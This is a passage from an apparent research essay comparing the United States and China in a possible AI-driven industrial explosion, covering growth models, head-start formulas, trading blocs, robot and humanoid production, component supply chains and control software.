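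Froman cites one Chinese figure that is a little more comparable to the American ones. China's industry ministry estimated that over 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025. That is higher than the 40.7% for large American firms, but the American figure covers every industry, and "some form" might mean a single camera that checks for defects.

Even where many firms have adopted AI, they can use it little and gain little from it. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve likewise find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that it has had little effect on national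 productivity so far. Manufacturing is in the lower half of American industries for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. It would be better to compare how much production work AI directs in each country and how much output rises as a result.

### Whether authoritarian rule would help

If institutions determine how fast industry grows, a government that can override objections might have an advantage. On a Forethought podcast in January 2026, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still lead an industrial explosion.

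A government that doesn't have to win elections could plausibly expand industry faster. It can take land for factories and power lines, approve them without long consultations, and ignore workers who object to being replaced. It can also hold down consumption so that more output goes into new machines. If automated industry doubled every year, a country that spent an extra year arguing over permits would have half as much as an otherwise equal rival.

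China's robot programme is a mild example. Robot makers everywhere struggle to turn a prototype into a useful product, because they need orders to improve their machines and customers want better machines before they order. Cheung says the Chinese state is now "organizing demand" by having state-owned firms go first. When a robot works well in one workplace, similar ones are supposed to adopt it. American robot companies tend to get small trials that bring in too little money and data.

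Democracies can do some of this too. In 2025 the US Defense Department promised MP Materials, an American producer of rare-earth magnets, a minimum price for ten years and a long-term order. Cheung wants federal agencies to become early buyers of robots in the same way. An authoritarian government could also move more slowly than a democracy if it feared protests by millions of unemployed workers.

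Advanced AI might make central planning work better than it has in the past, but a listener who commented on the Forethought podcast doubted that it could fully replace prices. AI could probably work out what materials and effort a table requires. Prices also reflect what people want and how much they would give up for it, which is much harder for a planner to discover. This objection matters less if the goal is to build as many factories as possible, since planners would mostly need to know about steel, power and machine parts. They would still need honest reports from factory managers, who often have reasons to exaggerate.

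### Waste, weak demand and political control

A government that can direct investment can also waste it, as the duplicated factories behind China's overcapacity show. In one of the best-known failures, a project to build a $20 billion chip plant in Wuhan collapsed in 2021 without producing any chips.

Waste would set a country back more in an industrial explosion than it does now, because a machine that is never built can't help build others. Suppose two countries start with the same amount of industry and each invests enough to double it every year, but one wastes a third of its investment. After five years, the wasteful country would have only about 40% as much industry as the other.

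Weak consumer demand is a problem mainly at the start. Chinese households consume about 40% of the country's GDP, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Guo and Xu argue that weak demand and falling prices will keep China from leading. These might slow automation, because a firm that can't sell what it already makes has little reason to buy robots and little profit to pay for them. Household spending would matter much less later, when most output consisted of machines for other factories. The state could buy the early robots itself, as it has begun to do, but officials would then choose which ones, with the same risk of waste.

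Political control could discourage the entrepreneurs who would develop the machines. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest public share sale up to that time, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. An entrepreneur who saw this might reasonably avoid building a robot company powerful enough to worry the government. American companies also face political risks, as the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, but they can usually challenge the government in court with some chance of winning.

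China became the world's largest manufacturer despite these weaknesses, so they would probably slow an industrial explosion there without preventing one. They would do the most harm while firms were still working out which robots and factory designs were worth building, since this takes many independent attempts and a willingness to abandon failures. If a good design already existed, perhaps developed by a foreign company, a government that could order thousands of copies would be in a much stronger position.

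## Starting size against growth rate

A country that leads in AI could overtake a rival with more industry by starting automated growth earlier, or by growing faster once both have started. The head start or extra speed it would need depends on the size of the industrial gap and on the doubling time.

### The head start a smaller country would need

Suppose one country has S times as much industry as another, and each country's industry doubles every T years once automated growth begins there. The smaller country can draw level only by beginning earlier. The head start it needs, H, is

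H = T × log₂(S)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two countries. If the larger country has twice as much industry, the gap is one doubling. If industry in both countries doubles every year once growth starts, the smaller country has to start a year earlier to catch up, and the two then stay level.

The gap in robots is much wider. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, and American factories almost 38,500, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is a ratio of 9.2, or 3.2 doublings, so at one doubling a year the United States would need a head start of about 3.2 years.

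America's lead in AI is probably six to 12 months. If all of that lead became a head start in production and industry doubled once a year, it would offset a 1.4- to 2-fold gap in starting size. To offset a 9.2-fold gap, industry would have to double every two to four months.

Annual installations of robots may overstate China's lead, since they cover one year's purchases and include imported robots. According to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025), China has about five times as many robots in use as the United States, a gap of only 2.3 doublings.

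Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large gap takes few doublings to close. Davidson, writing for Forethought, considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings while everyone else has about $400 trillion. Closing that gap takes less than nine doublings, so if the company had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson thinks that probably wouldn't happen soon after human-level AI, although he later added that a burst of progress in AI software would make it more plausible.

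### When one country grows faster

If two countries begin together but grow at different rates, the time until the smaller one draws level is

t = ln(S) / (g₁ − g₂)

Here g₁ is the smaller country's growth rate and g₂ is the larger country's. Both are continuous rates, equal to 0.69 divided by the doubling time in years.

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double about every year if it reinvested all its output, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. At those rates, a country a quarter of its rival's size would catch up in five years if it reinvested everything and the rival reinvested half. The smaller economy would double five times, from 1 unit to 32, while the larger one would double three times, from 4 units to 32.

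The catch-up date is sensitive to the assumptions. If halving reinvestment exactly halved the growth rate, the rival would double every two years and the smaller country would catch up after four years.

China might well reinvest more as well as start larger, because Chinese households consume a much smaller share of GDP than American households do. If China's industry doubled every year and America's every 20 months, China's lead in value added would grow from 1.6 times to 6.4 times in five years. Binder expects competition to push countries into reinvesting most of their output, which would narrow the difference in reinvestment.

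### How Binder calculates the growth rate

Binder's figures come from input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

Binder uses US government tables that cover 402 industries in 2017, the latest year available at this level of detail. Other official tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. The entries are in dollars but are detailed enough to track physical quantities, such as tons of steel, fairly closely.

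He finds the fastest possible growth using the mathematician John von Neumann's method. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that an economy can grow by a given factor only if its output of every good is at least that many times the amount it uses as input. Suppose an economy uses 10 units of steel and 10 of electricity, and makes 20 of steel and 15 of electricity. It can grow only by a factor of 1.5, because the extra steel is useless without more electricity. Moving some effort from steel to electricity would raise the limit until both goods grew equally fast.

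With hundreds of industries, the calculation works the same way. In each industry, output has to cover the materials that all the others use, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and the new equipment needed for growth:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The list x gives the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, the table A gives the materials used, D the equipment worn out, and K the equipment held. Only one growth rate g allows every industry to have positive output, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain. The equation has no consumption term because this version assumes that people consume nothing.

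In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder then replaces workers with machines. A $30,000 robot body working almost around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. Each industry buys robots and computing in proportion to its wages.

Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining, Binder estimates that the economy would double in about 1.2 years if factories ran at the rate they could manage in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. A two-year doubling time would double the length of every head start in the previous examples, so the United States would need more than six years to close a 9.2-fold gap.

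Binder finds similar growth rates for other rich countries. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour. A factory with many workers and little equipment is easier to copy once robots make labour cheap. If Binder is right, China would begin with more industry and also grow slightly faster, at least until American firms changed their methods.

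Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the calculations as a forecast, but they are more useful for comparing two countries that have both achieved full automation.

### The slow first years

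A doubling time of a year applies to an economy that mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings, whereas today's American economy mostly provides consumer goods and services. It has few robots that could replace workers, and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Doubling the number of power plants is slow because they need a lot of equipment and the country already has so many.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change from one economy to the other. If factories keep their present hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. Machinery and metals double within months, because current production is so small compared with what rapid growth requires.

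A head start therefore gives a much smaller advantage at first than the simple formula implies. In this model, a country that began a year before an otherwise equal rival would have less than 20% more energy at the end of that year. Once both had reached full speed, it would have about 70% more. An AI leader could be on course to win but have only a small industrial advantage for several years.

A country could speed up the start by saving and investing more of its output, but only up to about 70%. Beyond that, the limit is how fast its machinery and metal industries can expand, which favours countries where these industries are already large. The model describes the American economy. China makes far more steel and electricity, so it would probably get through the slow years sooner.

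The amount a country invests at the start matters less than how fast the investment grows. In a simpler version of the model, diverting 13% of GDP into automated industry doubles total output in about five years, while diverting 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

### How much better technology could help

Binder's calculation assumes that factories keep using today's methods, with robots in place of people. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates how fast the economy could grow if firms chose methods that suit robots, without new inventions. Firms would no longer need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs. AI could bring the average plant closer to the best ones, and builders could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Together with more labour-intensive methods, these changes would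 shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

The table shows what such an advantage could do for the United States. The second column gives the head start it would need if both countries doubled every 12 months. The other columns give the time it would take to overtake China if both started together and China doubled every 12 months, but the United States doubled faster.

| Measure, with China's size as a multiple of America's | Head start needed at equal growth | Time to overtake if America doubles every 8 months | Time to overtake if America doubles every 4 months |
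|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added (1.6) | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Gross output (3) | 19 months | 38 months | 10 months |
| Industrial robots in use (5) | 28 months | 56 months | 14 months |
| Robots installed in 2025 (9.2) | 38 months | 77 months | 19 months |

If American industry doubled three times as fast as China's, it would overtake China within two years on every measure here. This is the best quantitative argument for expecting the AI leader to win. But the methods that give a doubling time of four to eight months already exist, and some were common in the 1940s, so Chinese factories could adopt them too. To keep growing faster, the United States would need technology that China couldn't copy.

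Construction time also limits how much better technology can help. Suppose new equipment takes a fixed time L to start working. If each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With a delay of six months, an economy where r is 1 doubles in about 12 months. If its machines became four times as productive, it would double in about five months. Without any delay, the same improvement would cut the doubling time to a quarter. A superintelligent AI could probably shorten construction too, but concrete would still take time to set. An AI leader would therefore need to build faster as well as design better machines.

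### If growth keeps speeding up

So far each country has had a constant doubling time. Davidson's main argument for Forethought is that growth might instead keep accelerating. More output would pay for more robots and more AI research, which would make the next round of growth faster. If a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, then its output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and k measures how strongly output speeds up growth. The initial growth rate is kY₀, so a country with twice the output and the same k starts out growing twice as fast.

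Suppose the larger country starts with 2 units and grows at 10% a year, while the smaller one starts with 1 unit and grows at 5%. In the equation, k is 0.05 for both.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

The smaller country follows the same path ten years later, and this fixed delay leads to a far larger gap in output as growth accelerates. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year ten, which is impossible, so actual growth would have to depart from the equation before then.

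A moderate lead in economic size could become very large. In Forethought's footnotes, Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3% a year. If it stayed 14 years ahead and both economies eventually doubled every two years, its lead would be seven doublings, making its economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

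Overtaking is much harder in Davidson's equation than at constant growth rates. If both doubling times are constant, a smaller country that grows even slightly faster eventually overtakes its rival. In Davidson's equation, a smaller country that starts at the same time can overtake only if its k exceeds its rival's by more than the size ratio. Against a rival with 1.6 times its industry, each unit of its output would have to raise its growth rate by more than 1.6 times as much as a unit of the rival's output does.

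A head start in AI could still reverse the outcome. If the United States began early enough to match China's industry before China's growth took off, it would have the larger industrial base when acceleration began, and its lead would widen under the same equation. The two countries are so close in value added that a delay of a few months in either one could decide which pulled ahead.

An obvious objection to the equation is that it leaves out trade and learning between countries. Davidson puts the American economy at eight times Britain's, or three doublings. At one doubling every 30 years, the equation puts Britain 90 years behind, but Britain isn't using American technology from the 1930s.

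### Why more than half of world output matters

A country that trades can grow using its partners' factories as well as its own. A German firm can use Japanese machine tools and Korean batteries, so the three countries grow partly as one economy. The relevant size is therefore that of the trading bloc.

The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the remaining countries could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it, so threatening to stop trading would give it little bargaining power. With more than half of world output, it could outgrow all other countries even if they united against it. This is why Davidson says a country or bloc needs more than half.

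He thinks a single country might come to produce most of the world's output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world GDP grew eightfold, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72% of world GDP. The same relative growth would raise China's share from about 20% to two thirds.

The British example isn't very reassuring on timing. Growing eightfold relative to others takes three doublings, which at one doubling a year requires a three-year head start. That is several times longer than America's probable lead in AI. Britain also took four centuries to grow that much, and its share never came near half of the world total.

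Manufacturing value added is a better measure than GDP for an industrial explosion, because GDP also includes things like restaurant meals and rents, which can't be used to build factories. The last column of this table gives the head start needed to reach half of world manufacturing if output doubles every year while everyone else's stays constant.

| Country or bloc | Share of world value added, 2024 | Head start needed |
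|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 27 months |
| China | 28% | 17 months |
| United States, European Union, Japan and South Korea | 41% | 6 months |
| The same with India, Mexico, Britain, Canada, Taiwan and Australia | about 51% | none |

No country has close to half of world manufacturing. Davidson says that America and its allies already have more than half of world GDP, but only the widest coalition has more than half of manufacturing, and only just. Without India and Mexico, it would have about 46%. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices would probably put even the widest coalition below half.

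To reach half of world manufacturing, China would need partners with another 22%, which is more than the United States has. But either side may need less than half, because half is necessary only if everyone else unites against it. If India and Mexico traded with both sides, each bloc would only need to be larger than the other.

### Whether followers could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure about the effect of copying. During the twentieth century, countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. In an industrial explosion, followers could also copy technology that the leader had to discover for itself.

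The leader's own companies would help its rivals do this. Suppose an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one. Both firms gain, and German engineers learn how the machine works. The sale makes the United States richer but may reduce its share of world output, and neither firm has any reason to care about that. To prevent that, the government would have to block many profitable sales, including some to friendly democracies, and most Americans might not support doing so.

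Davidson therefore concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies extending today's controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also attempt this, since it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block sales of the technology.

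Even without such an effort, rivals with weaker AI might copy too slowly at first, as Kokotajlo argues. They could still catch up later by copying if the leader's technology reached physical limits and its growth slowed, unless the leader had already claimed resources they couldn't reach, such as those in space.

The easier it is to copy designs, the more the result depends on starting size. China could keep a lead in factories even if everyone used the same designs, whereas a smaller country that leads in AI would need better designs to overtake it.

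### What the formulas leave out

The formulas for head starts and crossing times treat all industry as interchangeable, but much of a country's capital would be little use in an industrial explosion. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, mostly in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that converting this capital would bring the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. People still need most of these buildings and equipment, and a house contains few parts that a robot factory can use.

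The useful part of the starting stock includes machine tools, metal plants, power stations and robot factories. China's lead over the United States in this equipment could easily be larger than its lead in value added, although nobody has published a good estimate. If China had five times as much of it, and capacity doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about 28 months, compared with eight months based on value added.

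A shortage of one input could also slow everything else. Binder thinks a few tasks that robots can't do wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument is more convincing for simple work than for tasks that take years of training. Binder also assumes that automation is complete from the first day, whereas the economists Jones and Tonetti model it as a process that continues over time, using evidence from the past 70 years of American growth.

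Chips could also be in short supply. In the online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested that advanced chip production would be the main limit on growth. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, and a bigger chip industry could make up for long production times. The reader replied that more spending might not expand such a complicated industry quickly. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied the problem in detail. If chips did limit growth, every country's industry would take longer to double, which would normally help the country that starts with more of it. That country is China, but it might be unable to use its advantage because it is short of advanced chips.

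War could end the contest before the smaller country caught up, a possibility Davidson leaves out of his analysis. In the example where a country starts at a quarter of its rival's size and draws level after five years, the rival still has 2.3 times as much industry after two years. The smaller country has also added no weapons by then, because it has put all its output into new factories. Its rival has had half its output to spend on other things, including arms.

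A larger country that expected to lose its lead would therefore have a reason to attack early. Destroying half of the smaller country's factories would set it back by one doubling, or one year if its output doubled annually. If growth were accelerating as in Davidson's equation, the smaller country would take longer to recover, because with half the output it would also grow half as fast.

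## Who builds the robots

An industrial explosion would need roughly as many robots as there are factory workers today. China installs most industrial robots and makes nearly all of the world's humanoids. But Japanese and European companies make many of the best industrial robots and the most precise parts, and American companies lead in the software that could let robots handle unfamiliar work.

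### Installing robots and making them

Factories worldwide installed a record 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, 2026). Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that repeat one job, such as welding. The number in use rose by 9% to 5 million, a rate that would double the total in about eight years. China has over 2 million of them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth but much slower than an industrial explosion.

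| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |

Chinese companies supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots that Chinese factories installed. Those robots made up about a third of the world's installations, so China makes a much smaller share of the world's robots than it buys, even if exports add something. Chinese companies' share of their home market was 57% in 2024 and fell because foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by 27%.

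Foreign companies do best in China in the industries that have used robots longest. In 2024, Chinese suppliers had 31% of the Chinese market for robots in car factories, 59% in electronics, 80% in food and drink and 100% in textiles, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents the success in newer markets as an early sign that Chinese companies are out-innovating their rivals. That interpretation looks less convincing after 2025, when Chinese installations fell by 37% in food and drink and by 92% in textiles but rose by 38% in car factories.

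*Embodied AI*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that the Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's Fanuc still dominate the market for high-end industrial robots, while Chinese companies lead in cheaper ones. The United States has no industrial-robot maker of comparable size.

A foreign brand can add to China's capacity if it builds its robots there. For example, KUKA, a German company with a Chinese owner, has a factory in Guangdong where robots make other robots.

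MERICS puts China's production at 556,000 industrial robots a year. That is close to IFR's worldwide total, so the Chinese figure probably includes simpler machines that IFR leaves out. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, because they can collect subsidies for them.

### Counting humanoids

China shipped over 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, according to the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). A second Chinese body counted just over 30,000 from Chinese makers (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

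Market research firms counted far fewer humanoid robot shipments. Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own count. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's figures, and *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (Chi and Zhang, 2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's. *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* (Humanoid.guide) adds Smart Analytics Global's figures for the two largest makers, both Chinese.

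| Firm that counted | World shipments, January to June 2026 | Share from Chinese makers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 95% | 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | at least 86% | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | over 97% | 8,400 | 5,900 |

The 40,000 figure is hard to reconcile with these. The five largest makers in Counterpoint Research's count shipped about 19,000 robots between them, and the fifth, Leju Robotics, shipped only 650. More than 30 smaller companies would each have had to ship about as many as Leju to bring the total to 40,000. China has over 140 humanoid makers, so this isn't impossible, but the committee more likely used a wider definition.

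China's share is much less uncertain than the total. Whether the world shipped 19,000 or 41,000 robots, all makers outside China combined shipped only about 600 to 1,250 of them by these counts. Some sources, such as TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), give a lower figure of 77.9%, but that appears to be the share that Chinese customers bought, not the share that Chinese companies made.

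The research firms' definitions are also broad. IDC (2026) includes humanoids on wheels, and Smart Analytics Global includes compact models as well. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). Including wheeled robots seems fair, since factory floors are flat and AgiBot's wheeled G2 already works on electronics and car-parts lines. But many of the compact models are for performances, teaching and research, and would be of little use in a factory.

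### How many do factory work

Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 19% went to greeting or serving customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while the world's factories install around 300,000 industrial robots in the same length of time. IDC's breakdown is similar, with 69% going to labs, classrooms, stages and government data centres.

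Probably a minority of those 4,000 do a job that a company would otherwise pay a person to do, though nobody seems to have counted. MERICS describes most uses as small trials of limited tasks, and quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Some of the demand also comes from investors in the makers. China Mobile, a state-backed phone company that owns a stake in Unitree, bought $17 million of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and others in 2025.

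The robots that collect data may still be a good investment. Tesla lacks a fleet of robots to learn from, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise tasks (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Thousands of Chinese humanoids are already practising tasks to collect data.

### What American companies make

American companies have made few humanoid robots so far. The consultancy Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, of which Figure AI made 2% (roughly 260) and Agility Robotics and Tesla made 1% each (roughly 130), according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Their output in 2026 is unclear, but IDC's count implies that all non-Chinese makers together made at most about 1,250 in the first half of the year. These counts may omit robots that a company builds and keeps for itself.

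Tesla could quickly change who builds humanoid robots. In October 2026 it began early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. At full speed, the line would make more humanoids in two weeks than IDC counted worldwide in six months. Elon Musk said that reaching this rate would take at least a year, and that Tesla would start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

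There are good reasons to expect delays. Tesla has not published its current output, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Each Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest to arrive will limit production. Tesla is also still changing the hand's design. The fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but able to survive constant wear, and Musk pointed out that robots can't heal as human skin does.

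### Who makes the parts

Each joint of a humanoid robot needs a motor and usually a gear reducer, which trades the motor's speed for force. Chinese companies make most of the ordinary motors and the rare-earth magnets inside them, and Beijing could withhold those magnets. The most advanced servo motors still come from outside China. Japan's Nabtesco leads in large gear reducers, while China's Leaderdrive dominates the Chinese market for a smaller, very precise type.

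Some robot joints use a screw to convert the motor's rotation into straight-line motion. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the ball screws that robots need for precise positioning.

Batteries are much less of a problem, because carmakers already buy so many. A humanoid's battery holds around 2 kilowatt-hours, compared with 50 or more in a typical electric car. The electric and hybrid cars China made in 2025 have enough battery capacity for well over 100 million humanoids. Many of a humanoid's sensors also come from the car industry. The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses its self-driving software to help its humanoid navigate.

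The robots' chips are mostly American designs. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot were among the first customers for Nvidia's newest robot computer. American export controls have focused on chips for data centres and left robot chips mostly unrestricted, but that could change.

A Chinese research group cited by MERICS gave Japan an A for motors, reducers, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The United States got an A for computing and scored higher than China on robot hands. These grades are more encouraging for the United States and its allies together than for the United States alone. But they measure competitiveness, and China may still be able to make far more parts that are good enough.

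### What a robot costs with and without Chinese parts

The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from $37,000 a year earlier, according to IDC. Small models lower this average. MERICS puts the price of industrial humanoids in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $44,000 to $74,000.

Estimates of how much Chinese parts save differ widely. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that local parts help make Chinese robots at least 20% cheaper than foreign ones on average. The bank also found that building Optimus without any Chinese parts would nearly triple its cost, from $46,000 to $131,000. Both figures can be right because the 20% estimate compares Chinese robots with foreign ones that already contain many Chinese parts.

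Access to Chinese parts could determine whether American factories buy humanoids at all. MERICS cites a Chinese brokerage that puts the break-even price in China at 160,000 yuan, or about $24,000. The brokerage assumes that a robot replaces one worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year, and that the buyer wants the money back within two years. By the same rule, a robot that replaced an American worker earning $40,000 could cost up to $80,000. Optimus would cost well under that limit if it were built with Chinese parts, but would exceed it without them. If it worked two full shifts a day, it would pay for itself within two years even without Chinese parts, so more reliable robots would reduce America's dependence on them.

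### Bodies and control software

Cheap robot bodies are of little use if they can't work by themselves. Grant-Chapman and colleagues note that in many demonstrations a person steers the humanoid remotely because the software can't yet do the job. Developers hope to fix this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Google DeepMind built the first, and most of the leading ones are American. Chinese models tend to have narrower uses. Galbot, for example, has separate models for grasping objects, navigating and working in shops.

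*Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) reports that developers typically build AI models for robots by adding vision and movement modules to a large language model. General-purpose language models can also plan a robot's actions and write code to control it. Progress in ordinary AI models may therefore carry over to robots, which would help the country that leads in AI.

A robot that works alone in a factory has to be very reliable. SemiAnalysis says that replacing a worker often requires about 99.99% accuracy. A robot that handled one part a minute and succeeded 96% of the time would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.99%, it would fail about once in 20 shifts. Many failures may be harmless, since a robot that drops a part can often pick it up again, but someone has to watch for the others.

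The need for remote steering supports Ajeya Cotra's view that humanoids mainly lack good "brains", but Tesla's experience counts against it. Musk lists the AI, the mechanical design and durability as separate unsolved problems. Better software might compensate for a clumsy hand, but it couldn't do much about a hand that broke after a month.

### American software on Chinese bodies

American software could run on Chinese robots, and to some extent it already does. Unitree trains its robots in Nvidia's simulator, and Galbot used another Nvidia program to create its grasping data. Moving a control model from one robot to another takes work, because makers use different hands, joints and sensors. But a company wanting to sell control software widely would have a strong reason to support the best-selling robots, which are Chinese.

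If the robots worked in China, most of the physical gain would stay there, and competition from Chinese software would limit what an American company could charge for its software. In March 2025, for instance, a team of UBTech humanoids worked in a car factory using a model based on DeepSeek R1, according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer. The American government might also forbid the sale.

The United States would gain more by importing Chinese robot bodies and running American software on them at home. It would get robots sooner and more cheaply, and could use them to build its own parts factories. But this would depend on China continuing to sell them, and China might stop once it saw how they were being used. American officials would also worry that a Chinese maker could have hidden ways to control the robots.

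If the two countries stopped trading robots, China would still make about 95% of the world's humanoids. Robots made elsewhere would each have to do 19 times as much work as a Chinese one to match China's total output. Better software could make that much difference only if Chinese robots were still too unreliable to be worth running. Robots that fail once in three attempts are useless in any number, while those that fail once in 25 might be useful with some supervision.

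An American lead in software would therefore be most valuable after American robots became reliable enough and before Chinese ones did. If that period lasted six to 12 months, like the probable lead in AI models, it would be too short for the United States to catch up in hardware. Tesla expects to need at least a year to bring one line up to full speed, and it has already installed most of that line. The lead could be longer in robotics than in AI models, since rivals can't copy physical training data as easily as they can question a chatbot, but Chinese companies are collecting a lot of their own data.

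### From thousands to tens of millions

Today's robot output is tiny compared with what a rapid build-out would need. If one robot replaced about four workers, as Binder assumes, China would need 26 million robots to replace its 105 million manufacturing employees, and the United States would need about 3 million. If robots were half as efficient as people, as UBTech estimates, both numbers would double. The United States could therefore automate its existing factories with far fewer robots, but its industry would still be smaller than China's.

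Counterpoint Research expects the world to ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If shipments kept tripling each year, they would reach 20 million a year in early 2032. IDC forecasts just over 750,000 in 2030, which implies shipments will only double each year. At that pace, they would reach 20 million around 2035. Both dates assume growth continues far beyond the forecast periods.

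Not all of these robots would need to be humanoids. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think factory owners may well decide that simpler, cheaper machines are good enough, and owners could design the layout of new factories to suit them. China's lead in humanoids would then matter less, but China also installs the most industrial robots and makes many of the parts that both kinds use.

Precision parts would probably run short before metal or batteries. A standard industrial arm has six joints, each with a gear reducer, so the robots installed in 2025 needed at most about 3.6 million reducers. If a humanoid needed 20, 20 million humanoids would need 400 million, more than 100 times as many. Gear makers would first need many more of the machine tools that cut the gears. Japan, Germany and China already make both reducers and machine tools in quantity, so the United States would start slowly without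 help from at least one of them.

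## Factory know-how, supplier clusters and skilled workers

A country could buy the machine tools that cut robot gears and still be unable to make good gears with them. A factory's productivity depends largely on its workers' habits and the firms around it, which don't come with the equipment. Established manufacturers would therefore have an advantage that newcomers couldn't simply buy, unless AI could learn the same things much faster than people do.

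### What blueprints leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and that is hard to write down or transfer. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he describes an imported machine for blowing light bulbs that he had watched in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a flawless bulb, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

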